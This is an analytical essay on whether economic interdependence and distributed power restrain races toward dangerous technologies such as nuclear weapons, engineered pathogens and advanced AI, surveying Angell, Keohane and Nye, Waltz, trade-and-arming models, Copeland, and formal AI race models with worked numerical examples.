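# Whether interdependence and distributed power reduce races toward dangerous technologies

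## The claim and what its terms mean

A few technologies can kill large numbers of people far from where they were built. Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens are the standard examples, and many researchers now include advanced artificial intelligence (AI). When rivals develop such a technology at the same time, each has a reason to hurry or skip precautions for fear that the other will finish first. International relations scholars have long asked whether the ties between rivals can restrain them, and the spread of AI has revived the question.

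There are two main arguments that interdependence and distributed power reduce races toward dangerous technologies. The first is that rivals who depend on each other for trade, credit or components would lose more than they gained from a race that broke those ties. The second is that when enough actors hold power, nobody can gain a decisive advantage (a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on every rival), so racing for one isn't worthwhile. Critics of the first argument reply that dependence provokes rivals to break free of it, and that failures spread between connected systems. Critics of the second reply that each additional holder of a dangerous capability adds to the chance of disaster.

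A rough inequality helps to locate the disagreement. Suppose that racing raises a side's chance of finishing first by *p*, that finishing first rather than second is worth *G*, and that the extra effort costs *c*. Suppose also that the rival responds by breaking off ties with probability *q*, at a loss of *L*. Racing then pays when

*pG* > *c* + *qL*

Mutual dependence raises *L*, and spread-out power shrinks *G*. But *L* matters only if *q* is well above zero, and a rival that would hurt itself by breaking the ties has good reason to keep them. Deeper dependence may therefore make a rupture both more damaging and less likely, so *qL* could rise or fall. The inequality leaves out harm to bystanders because neither side bears it.

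### Races, dangerous technologies and dependence

A race here is a contest in which each side speeds up or takes more risk because it fears that a rival will get there first, so it would slow down if it learned that the rival had quit. Two companies that both move fast because customers want the product are not racing in this sense, since neither would slow down if it learned that the other had quit.

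This use of "race" is looser than "arms race". In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that military competition in AI did not meet the traditional definition of an arms race. AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a missile, and countries adopt it across whole economies. He still thought that the perception of a race could lead governments to cut corners on testing and field unsafe systems. For safety, that perception matters more than what the competition is called.

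A dangerous technology is one whose use or failure could cause mass harm, including to people outside the country or company that built it. The definition includes failure because a developer who doesn't intend to attack anyone can still have an accident.

Two sides are interdependent if each would be significantly worse off if the ties between them broke. Trade volume is a poor measure of this. Two countries can trade heavily but depend little on each other if either could soon buy the same goods elsewhere, while a small trade in one irreplaceable part can leave a whole industry vulnerable to a cutoff.

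### Angell and the futility of conquest

Norman Angell, who managed production of the *Daily Mail*'s continental edition, made the first form of the claim famous. In 1909 he published a pamphlet on the Anglo-German armaments rivalry, which he expanded into a book the next year. The book sold two million copies in twenty-five translations, according to McMaster University's *Sir Norman Angell, a Lifelong Proponent of Peace*.

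*The Great Illusion* (Angell, 1910) argues that conquest does not enrich the conqueror's citizens. The division of labour and fast communication had made the wealth of industrial countries depend on loans and commercial contracts. An invader who confiscated property would wreck the credit that gave the property its value. Because the invader's own banks and firms relied on the same credit, Angell expected the damage at home to exceed the value of the loot. If the invader left property alone, the invading country's citizens would gain nothing. When Germany annexed Alsace, he wrote, no individual German gained a single mark's worth of Alsatian property.

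Angell offered bond prices as a check. Belgian three per cent government bonds stood at 96 and German ones at 82, so lenders accepted a return of about 3.1 per cent from Belgium but wanted about 3.7 per cent from Germany. If military power produced prosperity and security, the German bonds should have had the higher price. The comparison is suggestive at best, because Belgium also had a neutrality treaty behind it. Angell mentioned this objection but set it aside, saying that he was also asking whether political power could bring a positive economic gain.

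In a preface dated October 1913, Angell described his argument as "not that war is impossible, but that it is futile", though many people remember him as saying that a great war could not happen. Wyne (2014), in *Disillusioned by the Great Illusion*, quotes a letter of March 1913 in which Angell called war between Britain and Germany "extremely likely", and a weary reply to the *New York Times* in 1915 denying that he had ever written a book to prove war impossible. However, Wyne also repeats another writer's report that Angell announced in 1914 that the European powers would never fight each other again. If he did, he contradicted his own books. The war of 1914 refutes the forecast that others attributed to him, but it barely affects his claim about who profits from conquest.

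Angell thought interdependence would reduce arming, meaning spending on the means of conflict whether or not conflict follows, only if people *believed* that conquest was no longer profitable. The motive for attack would then fade, and with it the need for defence. Readers tend to overlook this condition. Ceadel (2015), in *Angell, Ralph Norman*, records that until all sides accepted the thesis, Angell would not have cut Britain's defence budget "by a single sovereign". Ceadel attributes this partly to a wish to please conservative backers, some of whom hoped that Germany's fleet-builders would read the book. He also finds Angell inconsistent, because the book argues that new territory brings a country no benefit. That implies that giving up territory would do no harm, which is hard to reconcile with paying for a navy to defend it.

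Angell's argument is also hard to apply to technology, because the penalty he describes for conquest is automatic. When an invader seizes assets, credit collapses without anyone deciding to punish the invader, so *q* in the inequality above is close to one. A country that builds a dangerous technology first has seized nothing, and trade can continue unless somebody chooses to interrupt it. Angell himself was writing during a naval race between two countries that traded heavily with each other.

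### Sensitivity, vulnerability and leverage

In the 1970s two American political scientists, Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, defined the subject's terms more exactly, mainly in their book *Power and Interdependence* (1977). They described an ideal type, "complex interdependence", in which societies deal with each other through many channels, military security does not always rank above other issues, and force matters less. They thought most real relations fell between this picture and the traditional one of states competing for power.

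Their distinction between two kinds of dependence, sensitivity and vulnerability, is more useful here. Sensitivity is how quickly and badly a break in the relationship hurts a country before policies can change. Vulnerability is how much it still hurts after the country has adjusted. Two countries may import the same share of their oil and suffer equally in the first weeks of an embargo. If one can turn to domestic wells at moderate cost and the other has no such alternative, they are equally sensitive, but the second is far more vulnerable.

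One country can also be more sensitive than another but less vulnerable. In an invented example, country A loses $10 billion a month for the first six months after a break, then finds new suppliers and loses $1 billion a month. Country B loses $4 billion a month from the start and never finds a substitute. A is more sensitive, and B is more vulnerable. A's total losses are larger until month 18, when both have lost $72 billion, and B's are larger after that. A therefore has the stronger bargaining position in a dispute that will last a decade, but B has it in a race that both expect to end within a year, even though only A can find new suppliers.

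Dependence is asymmetric when one side would lose much more than the other if the ties broke. The less dependent side can then credibly threaten to cut them. Keohane and Nye saw such asymmetries as a source of power, but it is uncertain whether they also restrain racing. The more dependent side may hold back, or it may spend heavily to replace what it depends on. The current contest between the United States and China over chips and minerals has elements of both.

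### Waltz's reply

Kenneth Waltz disliked the vocabulary of interdependence. He was the leading theorist of structural realism, which explains state behaviour by the distribution of power and the absence of a world government. *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) argued that "interdependence" ought to mean roughly equal dependence, and that the phrase "asymmetric interdependence" made strong and weak states sound as though they were on the same footing. Waltz had already called interdependence an ideology in 1970, one that Americans used to hide their leverage over others. His objection has some force, and the term "asymmetric dependence" avoids the worst of the problem.

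Waltz's substantive objection is that close ties create more occasions for conflict. When two societies are tightly connected, each is affected by what the other does, starts to treat the other's domestic decisions as its own business, and tries to control them. Governments notice this and, when they can, avoid relying on goods that a rival might withhold in a crisis. Waltz cited Japan's managed trade as an example.

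Waltz thought interdependence was a weak force in either direction, though people often quote him as if he thought it causes war. The planned Soviet economy bound its regions together far more closely than trade binds separate states, yet the country fell apart, as did Yugoslavia. These examples show that economic ties can fail to hold a political union together, but they are little evidence about whether trading rivals build weapons more slowly. His point about causation is a bigger problem for the optimists. Goods and capital flow freely where people already expect peace, so Waltz suspected that interdependence was more an effect of peace than a cause of it. If he was right, trade and peace could be correlated even if trade did nothing to promote peace.

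Elsewhere, Waltz argued that interdependence was low and, if anything, declining, and that it had been more characteristic of Europe before the First World War.

### Three arrangements that people call distributed power

The second form of the claim is ambiguous because "distributed power" can mean several rivals of similar strength, many actors who each hold the full capability, or control split so that several actors must consent before any of them can act. A situation can fit one of these meanings and be far from the others.

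Suppose three equally strong governments each have a method for making a lethal virus, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of deciding to use it in any given year. The chance that at least one of them uses it that year is about 3 per cent.

If somebody publishes the method and a hundred laboratories master it, power is by one measure spread more widely than before. But if each laboratory has the same one per cent chance of using it in a given year, the chance that at least one does rises to about 63 per cent.

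Suppose instead that the three governments had locked the method away so that at least two of them must agree before anyone can use it. The chance that two or more want to use it in the same year is about 0.03 per cent. Requiring all three to agree would lower that to one in a million, but it would also let a single government veto any beneficial use, such as work on a vaccine. These figures assume that the governments decide independently, though governments in the same crisis may well reach the same decision, and a consent rule does not stop a leak from a shared laboratory. Still, the risks differ too much for these arrangements to share one name.

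Distributed power, in the strict sense, means that no single actor can use or withhold a decisive capability alone. The two-out-of-three rule is the only arrangement above that fits this definition. Publishing the method is decentralisation, which increases the number of actors who can build or use a capability without another's consent. Equal strength among rivals differs from both, since rivals can be equally strong while each is able to cause a catastrophe alone.

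### Four outcomes

People who argue about whether interdependence or distributed power "works" often have different results in mind, such as fewer wars, less arming, fewer safety shortcuts, or less concentration of power. Evidence for one of these effects does not establish the others.

War and arming are the easiest to distinguish. The United States and the Soviet Union armed on a vast scale for four decades without fighting each other directly. Waltz notes that Britain and Germany were each other's second-best customers, and Angell wrote about their naval rivalry years before it ended in war. Evidence that trading partners fight less often would not show that they spend less on weapons, because the reason they fight less might be that both are well armed.

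Cutting corners includes shortening tests, ignoring warnings, and releasing systems before their makers understand them. It can happen even when no war is expected and military budgets are not rising. It is the hardest of the four to observe from outside, because a developer that skipped a test and had no accident looks much like one that ran the test. But it may matter more than arming when a technology can cause mass harm by failing.

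A technological lead can concentrate power even if nobody pursued it as a weapon. CNAS cites the industrial revolution as the major historical example. In 1790 Europe produced about a quarter of the world's manufactures and China roughly a third. By 1900 Europe's share was 62 per cent and China's was six, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 per cent of the world's land surface. Military conquest contributed to this shift, and Europe's economic lead helped make that conquest possible.

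Concentration can also reduce safety in the narrower sense. A developer with no serious competitor can test for as long as it likes, but nobody else is in a position to object if it tests too little or uses what it has built to rule over everyone else.

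## Economic models of trade between rivals that arm

Economists have built formal models of the argument that trade restrains arming. In these models, each country chooses the level of arms spending that best serves its own interest, given what its rival spends. The models can show what conditions would have to hold for trade to restrain governments, though not that it does so in practice. Several of those conditions are hard to meet in a race for a dangerous technology.

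### Three ways that trade could restrain a rival

The oldest argument is about opportunity cost, the value of what a country gives up by fighting. Suppose two countries dispute an asset worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war that would cost it 10, so each expects 40 from fighting and would accept any settlement that gives it more. If the war would also end trade worth 15 to each side, each expects only 25 from fighting, and both would accept a wider range of settlements. A government that misjudges what its rival will accept is then less likely to start a war. For example, if one country demands 65, its rival is left with 35, which it would reject and fight over if it had no trade to lose, but would accept if war would end the trade.

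*Interstate Conflict and International Trade* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2025), a survey of the field, describes a model by Martin, Mayer and Thoenig in which trade between two rivals makes settlement more likely. But opening trade with third countries makes war more likely in the model, because the rivals then depend less on each other.

Trade can also help a government learn how much its rival cares about a dispute. Cutting trade is better evidence of determination than a threat, which a bluffing government can make just as easily, because cutting trade hurts the country that does it. Suppose a concession is worth 30 to a determined government and 10 to a bluffing one, and either would lose 20 by cutting ties. Only the determined government would accept that loss, so a rival that sees it cut ties learns that it is serious and can back down without a fight. The signal fails if the loss is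 only 5, because a bluffer would accept it too, or if it is 50, because neither government would. Signalling therefore works best at moderate levels of dependence, whereas the opportunity-cost argument gets stronger the more there is to lose. Signalling is also limited in a race, because cutting ties shows how much a government wants to stop its rival's programme but not whether it has a programme of its own.

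The remaining mechanism is that trade can raise or lower how much a country gains from an extra unit of arms, even without a war or an interruption of trade. In *Trade, Insecurity, and the Costs of Conflict*, Garfinkel, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2022) consider rivals that contest a resource such as oil but are too small to affect world prices. If the rivals would import oil under free trade, trade lowers its domestic price, so the contested oil is worth less and they arm less. If they would export oil, trade raises its price and they arm more.

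Trade also makes both countries richer, and both can spend part of the extra income on arms. Garfinkel and Syropoulos explain in their survey that, in models of this kind, the smaller country gains proportionally more from trade and puts a larger share of its gains into arms. Its power grows relative to its partner's, sometimes by enough to leave the larger country worse off than it would be without trade. A leader worried about being overtaken therefore has a reason to dislike even profitable trade.

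### When arming makes imports dearer

The most detailed case for restraint comes from Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Yotov (2019), in *Arming in the Global Economy*. In their model, each of two countries securely owns some labour and capital, and both claim a further stock of capital, such as land or an oil field. They choose their arms at the same time. The more arms a country has relative to its rival, the larger its share of the disputed stock. In the simplest case, if the countries have arms *a*₁ and *a*₂, the first country's share is

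*a*₁ / (*a*₁ + *a*₂)

Arms use up labour and capital. Each country turns whatever remains into consumer goods, and each is relatively better at making a different good.

Without trade, a country keeps arming until another unit of arms would win only as much as it costs, and it has no reason to care what its rival loses. Once the two trade, the rival's loss matters to it, because it buys the good that its rival makes best. Each piece of the disputed stock it captures leaves the rival with less to make exports from, while the country's own exports become more plentiful. Its imports therefore become more expensive relative to its exports, which economists call a worsening of its terms of trade.

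For two identical countries, a small change in output affects a country's welfare as follows:

change in welfare = (1 − 1/2*σ*) × change in own output + (1/2*σ*) × change in rival's output

All changes are percentages. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how readily consumers switch between the two goods when relative prices change. If *σ* is 2, a country's own output has a weight of three-quarters and its rival's one-quarter.

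In an invented example, an increase in arms wins a country resources worth 3 per cent of either country's output but costs 2.5 per cent to produce. The country's own output rises by 0.5 per cent, and its rival's falls by 3 per cent. Without trade, the country is 0.5 per cent better off, so it will want the arms. With trade, its welfare changes by 0.75 × 0.5 − 0.25 × 3, a loss of nearly 0.4 per cent, so it won't. Trade has no such effect if the two goods are perfect substitutes. If *σ* is 1 or less, identical countries don't arm at all.

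Each country also reacts to the other's cut. When the two arm about equally, a cut by one makes the other want to cut too. Garfinkel and colleagues show that both countries arm less under trade if their mixes of capital and labour are similar enough. The sizes of their economies matter less. If the mixes are very different, one country may start out far less armed than the other. When its rival cuts back, the less-armed country gains more from an extra unit of arms than before and may buy more, though total arming still falls. In their simulations, one country increased its arms only when the mixes were extremely different, but its rival can then end up worse off than without trade.

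The result reverses if the rivals don't trade with each other but sell the same good to a friendly third country. Shrinking the rival's output now reduces competition and raises the price of a country's own exports. In the example, if *σ* is still 2 and people spend half their income on the imported good, the weights become seven-eighths for the country's own output and *minus* one-eighth for its rival's. The increase in arms that was worth 0.5 per cent without trade is now worth about 0.8 per cent. Both rivals arm more, and the extra cost can exceed their entire gain from trade. A world with a lot of trade could therefore contain well-armed rivals, depending on who trades with whom.

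In this model, price changes discourage arming without anyone having to detect it or decide to punish it. In that respect it resembles Angell's account of credit collapsing under an invader. But this happens only if the countries are large enough to affect world prices and if arming takes productive resources away from the trading partner. The model also treats arms purely as a waste of resources, so spending less is always an improvement. That isn't true of a technology that a small and careless programme could turn into a disaster.

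### When winning removes the need to arm

In the 2019 model, the countries keep trading however much they arm. Garfinkel and Syropoulos added a choice between war and settlement in *International Trade and Stable Resolutions of Resource Disputes* (2022) and developed the model further in *Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace* (2025).

Two countries share a resource over two periods. In each period they first decide how much of it to turn into arms. If they settle, they divide the rest in proportion to their arms and then trade. No treaty can bind them for the second period, so they have to arm and bargain again. If either refuses to settle, war destroys a fraction of the resource and ends trade for good. The winner takes everything that survives, in both periods, and never has to arm again. The paper acknowledges that this last assumption is extreme, but it is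 useful here because it comes close to a decisive advantage.

Suppose the whole resource is 100 per period, the countries start with 50 each, and the second period counts for 80 per cent as much as the first. If both expect war, the model has each of them turn 45 of its 50 into arms. If both expect peace, they arm much less, but each could then gain by secretly arming for war and attacking. The formulas in the 2022 version give these results:

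| Gain from trade | Arms per side in peace | Payoff per side in peace | Attacker's expected payoff if war destroys nothing | Share that war must destroy to deter attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 25.0 | 25.0 | 39.4 | 36% |
| 19% | 22.2 | 33.0 | 42.1 | 21% |
| 41% | 20.0 | 42.4 | 44.4 | 5% |
| 100% | 16.7 | 66.7 | 48.4 | 0% |

In this model, gains from trade can replace the threat of destruction in deterring attack. Without those gains, the countries refrain from attacking only if war would be very destructive. If trade doubles the value of their output to them, peace holds even if war would destroy nothing, and they may not need to arm at all. In the second row, each side would get 33 from peace and could expect only 25 from a war that destroyed nothing if both armed for it, but neither can trust the other not to attack.

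In the model, equal strength, which people often recommend as a safeguard, also makes peace more fragile when war isn't very destructive and the gains from trade are modest. Peace then survives only if one country is much richer than the other. Equally rich countries arm heavily against each other, so each would save a lot on arms by defeating the other for good. A much poorer country can't afford enough arms to make an attack worthwhile, and its richer partner would save little by eliminating it.

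In this model, peace is also harder to keep when countries care more about the future, because they then place more value on a victory that would settle the dispute permanently. Theorists of repeated games often expect the opposite, since players who care about the future fear losing cooperation later. If both periods counted equally, two equal countries expecting war would turn the entire resource into arms in the first period. Garfinkel and Syropoulos note that laboratory evidence supports the prediction that peace is easier to keep when the future matters less.

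The destructiveness of war affects whether the countries fight, but not how much they arm once they expect to fight. Destruction shrinks the prize and the cost of pursuing it in the same proportion, so the best level of arms stays the same. If a shared hazard worked like this, it might deter rivals from entering a race but wouldn't slow those who had already decided to enter.

### Copeland and the trade that leaders expect

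Models with two periods already suggest that future trade matters. Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, makes it central to his theory. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), he argues that the missing variable in the debate is "a state's expectations of the future trade and investment environment" (quoted in an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable). A state that expects profitable trade to continue has a reason to stay peaceful, but one that expects to lose it has less to protect and may act while it is still strong. Dependence can therefore encourage either peace or conflict. Snyder (2015), in *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, explains that the outcome also depends on whether leaders think dependence will benefit them or make them vulnerable.

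An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a state would gain 40 from pulling ahead in some technology, after all costs except lost trade, but its rival would respond by ending trade worth 50. The state would lose 10 overall, so it holds back. Now suppose it believes the trade has a 70 per cent chance of ending whatever it does. By racing, it gives up only a 30 per cent chance of keeping the trade, so its expected loss falls to 0.3 × 50 = 15. It expects to gain 25 overall and races, even though current trade hasn't changed.

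If *e* is the chance that trade will end anyway, racing pays when

*G* > (1 − *e*)*L*

where *G* is the net gain from pulling ahead and *L* is the value of the trade. With a gain of 40 and trade worth 50, the state starts racing once *e* passes 20 per cent. It doesn't need to be very pessimistic. If the trade were worth 100, *e* would have to pass 60 per cent, so deeper dependence still helps to some extent.

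Trade stops discouraging the race if the state can use the race to prepare for a break. Suppose the programme also develops substitutes that would save 40 per cent of the loss, and that the state gets no substitutes if it waits. Racing makes the break certain but reduces the loss to 0.6 × 50 = 30, while waiting has an expected loss of 0.7 × 50 = 35. Racing is therefore better by 5 on trade grounds alone, before counting the 40 the state gains from being ahead. If the trade were worth 100, this advantage would double to 10, so greater dependence makes racing more attractive once leaders expect a break and can cushion it.

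Copeland tested his theory on historical cases, including Japan in 1941. According to the online magazine Responsible Statecraft, he found that interdependence played a moderate to strong causal role in thirty of forty case periods. Because the theory allows dependence to promote either peace or war, that count shows that trade often mattered, but not that it usually restrained anyone. It's also hard to establish what leaders expected from trade. A historian who infers pessimism from a hard-line policy can't then use that pessimism to explain the policy, so the evidence has to come from what leaders said or wrote before they chose the policy.

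In a review essay, Hu (2021) points out that the theory assumes states mainly want security, rather than welfare or honour. A government that pursues a technology for prestige might ignore poor trade forecasts, or race despite good ones. Copeland's later work also claims that domestic pressures don't shape rational leaders' commercial expectations, which the reviewer in City Journal's *How Commerce Drives Foreign Policy* found unconvincing. The later work adds an important feedback effect. Great powers try to secure markets and materials before a rival can cut them off, but this may alarm the rival and lead it to restrict trade. In the example above, if a state's precautions raised the chance of a break from 10 to 30 per cent, the state would switch from preferring to hold back to preferring to race.

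### Unequal dependence, decisive prizes and secret programmes

Suppose the first state would still lose 50 if trade ended but its rival would lose only 10, and that each would gain 40 by pulling ahead. The rival races because it would gain more than it could lose. The first state can threaten to end trade, but the threat isn't very believable because the first state would lose five times as much as the rival. If it does end trade, it has no trade left to protect and may as well race too, so trade restrains the pair only about as much as it restrains the less dependent state.

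The more dependent side can also be the one that attacks first. The survey by Garfinkel and Syropoulos describes a model by Bonfatti and O'Rourke in which an established power could blockade a rising one, cutting off imports that the rising power needs for both arms and consumption. If the rising power expects to become much more reliant on these imports, it may prefer to fight now. This inequality differs from the one that helped keep the peace in the two-period model, where one country was much richer and neither could blockade the other.

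A decisive prize can outweigh trade even when dependence is deep and mutual. If pulling ahead is worth 400 rather than 40, losing trade worth 50 hardly matters. Trade would have to be worth more than 400 to hold the state back, assuming the state expected it to last. It may not expect that, because a rival with a decisive advantage could later dictate the terms of trade or refuse to trade at all. A state that thinks its rival is close to winning should therefore put *e* near one, and present trade then does almost nothing to restrain it.

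Secrecy weakens the opportunity-cost argument more directly. A rival can't cut ties in response to a programme it doesn't know about. If it has an even chance of discovering the programme, the expected loss of trade in the original example falls from 50 to 25, so a gain of 40 makes racing worthwhile. The chance of discovery would have to exceed 80 per cent to deter racing. Costly signals don't solve this problem, since a government has to suspect a programme before it can show how strongly it objects. The two-period model offers little help because it assumes complete information.

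In the model of Garfinkel and colleagues, arming makes a country's imports more expensive even though neither country sees the other's arms before choosing its own. Import prices rise because the arming country wins part of the disputed stock, which leaves its trading partner with less to produce exports from. A hidden laboratory that designs a pathogen takes nothing from the partner while the work is under way, so the partner produces as much as before, import prices don't change, and the country faces no trade penalty for starting the work.

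## Race models: how the number of competitors changes risk

The trade models treat arms as a waste of resources, so they leave out the danger that a rushed programme will kill people. Race models include that danger. Competitors choose how much care to take, and more care makes them slower or weaker. Theorists can then vary the number of competitors and see how the chance of disaster changes. In some of these models every new competitor adds danger, but in at least one, two competitors are more dangerous than ten.

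### Skill, shortcuts and enmity

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, technical report 2013, journal version 2016) presents a model that most later work on AI races cites. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so the losers' shortcuts do no harm.

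A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is called "enmity". A team values a rival's success as much as its own when *e* is 0, and considers it as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1. Enmity measures how little rivals share in each other's success, so a joint project or an agreement to split profits would lower it even between people who can't stand each other. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) reuses the idea and suggests that a firm might prefer a rival's victory to a disaster because finishing first may not be worth much more than finishing second, or because a disaster may threaten a wider economy that the firm cares about. The second reason is close to Angell's argument about credit.

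Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. With *n* teams, each then chooses

*s* = *μ* / (*en*)

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. A small cut in safety improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the cut leads to a disaster only if the team goes on to win, which is less likely in a larger field. Each team therefore takes more risk as the field grows.

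The formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is 0.5:

| What teams know | Skill matters little (*μ* = 1): two teams | Five teams | Skill matters a lot (*μ* = 6): two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| only their own | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| everyone's | 42% | 67% | 8% | 19% |

More teams usually make a race more dangerous. The exception is a race in which skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In such a race, the weak teams are the ones that take shortcuts, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams than when there are fewer.

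Ignorance is the safest condition in every column. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*. If *e* is 0.5, a team with a lead of 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.2, leaving an 80 per cent chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.5 would let it take every precaution. A team that doesn't know how close its rival is can't cut precautions in response to a close race. It also can't add them when it is far ahead, but that matters less in this model.

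### A fixed pool of resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) makes the most direct recent argument against having many competitors. In its model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks, and each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and its arrival is more likely to end in catastrophe.

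They also find that a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the expected value is negative, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so the firm may as well compete and hope to win.

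Racing to build AGI can be rational for a firm even when AGI is a bad bet for the winner. Suppose four equal firms compete for a prize worth 100, and each would lose 100 in a disaster, which has a 60 per cent chance of happening. The winner can expect 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20. A firm in the race has a one-in-four chance of the prize if there is no disaster, so it expects 0.4 × 25 − 0.6 × 100 = −50. If it drops out and the other three carry on as before, the risk of disaster is still 60 per cent and it expects −60, so it does better by staying in.

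That conclusion depends on how much one firm's exit reduces the danger. If the chance of disaster fell below 50 per cent when the firm left, leaving would be the better choice. Leaving might well make that much difference if there were only two firms, but probably not if there were twenty, unless the firm was unusually reckless.

In this model, giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on risk reverses at the critical number of firms. UChicago Harris reports that when there are few firms, extra resources can make development safer because firms can then pursue both speed and safety. A cap on computing power, which many people propose as a safety measure, might therefore increase risk in an industry with few firms, even if it reduced risk in one with many.

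### Why two can be the worst number

A year earlier, one of the same economists reached almost the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025). In that paper's model, each competitor decides how loosely to restrain its technology. Looser restraints make the technology stronger in the contest, but they may cross an unknown threshold and trigger a catastrophe for everyone. This is a shared hazard, a risk that falls on all competitors, whichever of them causes it.

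The danger depends only on the competitor with the loosest restraints. Any competitor with tighter restraints could loosen them to match without adding risk, and doing so would improve its chance of winning. So all competitors end up with equally loose restraints. They don't loosen them further because the next one to do so would raise the risk for itself too.

Adding competitors weakens the temptation to go further, because a slight advantage is less likely to decide the contest against nine rivals than against one. A competitor's loss from being wiped out doesn't shrink when more people die with it. A larger field does make survival a little less valuable, since each competitor is less likely to win, but Polborn shows that this effect is weaker than the effect of a slight advantage mattering less, as long as the prize is worth no more than the loss from a catastrophe.

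In his numerical example, the benefit of winning is a tenth of the harm from a catastrophe. The risk in this case depends far more on how much strength affects who wins than on the number of competitors. If a small advantage in strength has only a moderate effect on who wins, the chance of catastrophe is about 6.7 per cent with two competitors, 6.1 per cent with three and 4.5 per cent with five. If strength is ten times as decisive, two competitors accept a 42 per cent chance of catastrophe for the same prize.

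These figures are for the safest equilibrium, meaning the safest set of choices that no competitor would want to change alone. It is always an equilibrium, too, for every competitor to be completely reckless, because one competitor's caution achieves nothing when the others take no care. We can't tell from theory which equilibrium real people would reach.

New competitors may also differ from the old ones, which matters because the most eager competitor alone determines how reckless the equilibrium is. If the third entrant values the prize twice as much as the first two do, the same formula gives a catastrophe probability of 11 per cent, up from 6.7 per cent. The model also assumes that no competitor adds an independent chance of an accident. That may be reasonable for the fear that inspired Polborn's example, that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, because the atmosphere either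 ignites at a given yield or doesn't. The assumption fits poorly if a hundred laboratories are working with a virus, because each could leak it.

### Gan's price for a month of delay

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the pressure to hurry. The competitors are frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable AI models. They compete from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable, and keeps to that share throughout. Another 5 per cent goes to safety research. Moving more slowly gives safety knowledge time to build up before the most dangerous models arrive.

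Let *V* be the reduction in total hazard if every lab took one month longer. A lab accepts a month's delay only if

*V* > *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1) × *Π* / (*Π* + *NB*)

*N* is the number of labs. The monthly discount rate *r*, 0.25 per cent, is how much less a payoff is worth if it comes a month later. Gan sets *Π*, the prize for commercial leadership, at three times *B*, the value each lab keeps whether or not it wins. *κ* measures how much a head start helps. He sets it at 0.075, so each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08, and a year's lead by about 2.5.

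The formula is easier to follow from the point of view of one lab among three. A month's delay costs it 0.25 per cent of its expected payoff through discounting and another 2.5 per cent through worse odds of winning the prize. Its own delay removes only a third of *V*, because the other two labs haven't slowed down. The delay is therefore worthwhile only if *V* exceeds 3 × 2.75 per cent, or about 8.3 per cent. For two, three and four labs the calculation is:

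- two labs: 0.50 + 7.5 × 1 × 3/5 = 5.0 per cent
- three labs: 0.75 + 7.5 × 2 × 3/6 = 8.3 per cent
- four labs: 1.00 + 7.5 × 3 × 3/7 = 10.6 per cent

The more labs there are, the more danger each one must be able to remove before it will wait. Gan compares these races with a common rule that sets one research share for every lab to maximise their joint payoff:

| | Hurdle for a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
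|---|---|---|---|---|
| common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| two labs racing | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| three labs racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| four labs racing | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

These probabilities follow from assumed inputs and are not forecasts. Gan took two of the inputs, the 75 per cent and the 18 months, from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose *κ* so that three labs would spend half their computing power on research. The 53 and 81 per cent are what the same assumptions imply for other numbers of labs. When he starts from a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe with three labs, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent. He notes that surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, but below about 12 per cent, no value of *κ* makes three labs choose the research share he assumed.

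When the chance of catastrophe starts at 75 per cent, competition for the prize contributes more to the racing than the labs' neglect of harm to each other. If the winner didn't depend on speed, the three labs would spend only 0.33 per cent of their computing power on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 12 per cent. If each lab instead counted all the hazard from its own research but still competed for the prize, the chance would fall to 33 per cent. When the chance starts at 25 per cent, the second change reduces it more than the first. In both cases the two causes reinforce each other, so there is no single correct figure for how much of the danger comes from competition for the prize.

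### When each lab brings its own hazard

Part of Gan's result comes from his assumption that, at any given speed, the industry's total hazard is the same however many labs there are. If there are four labs, for example, each contributes a quarter of it. A lab in a larger industry therefore has less reason to slow down, because its own research makes less difference to the total.

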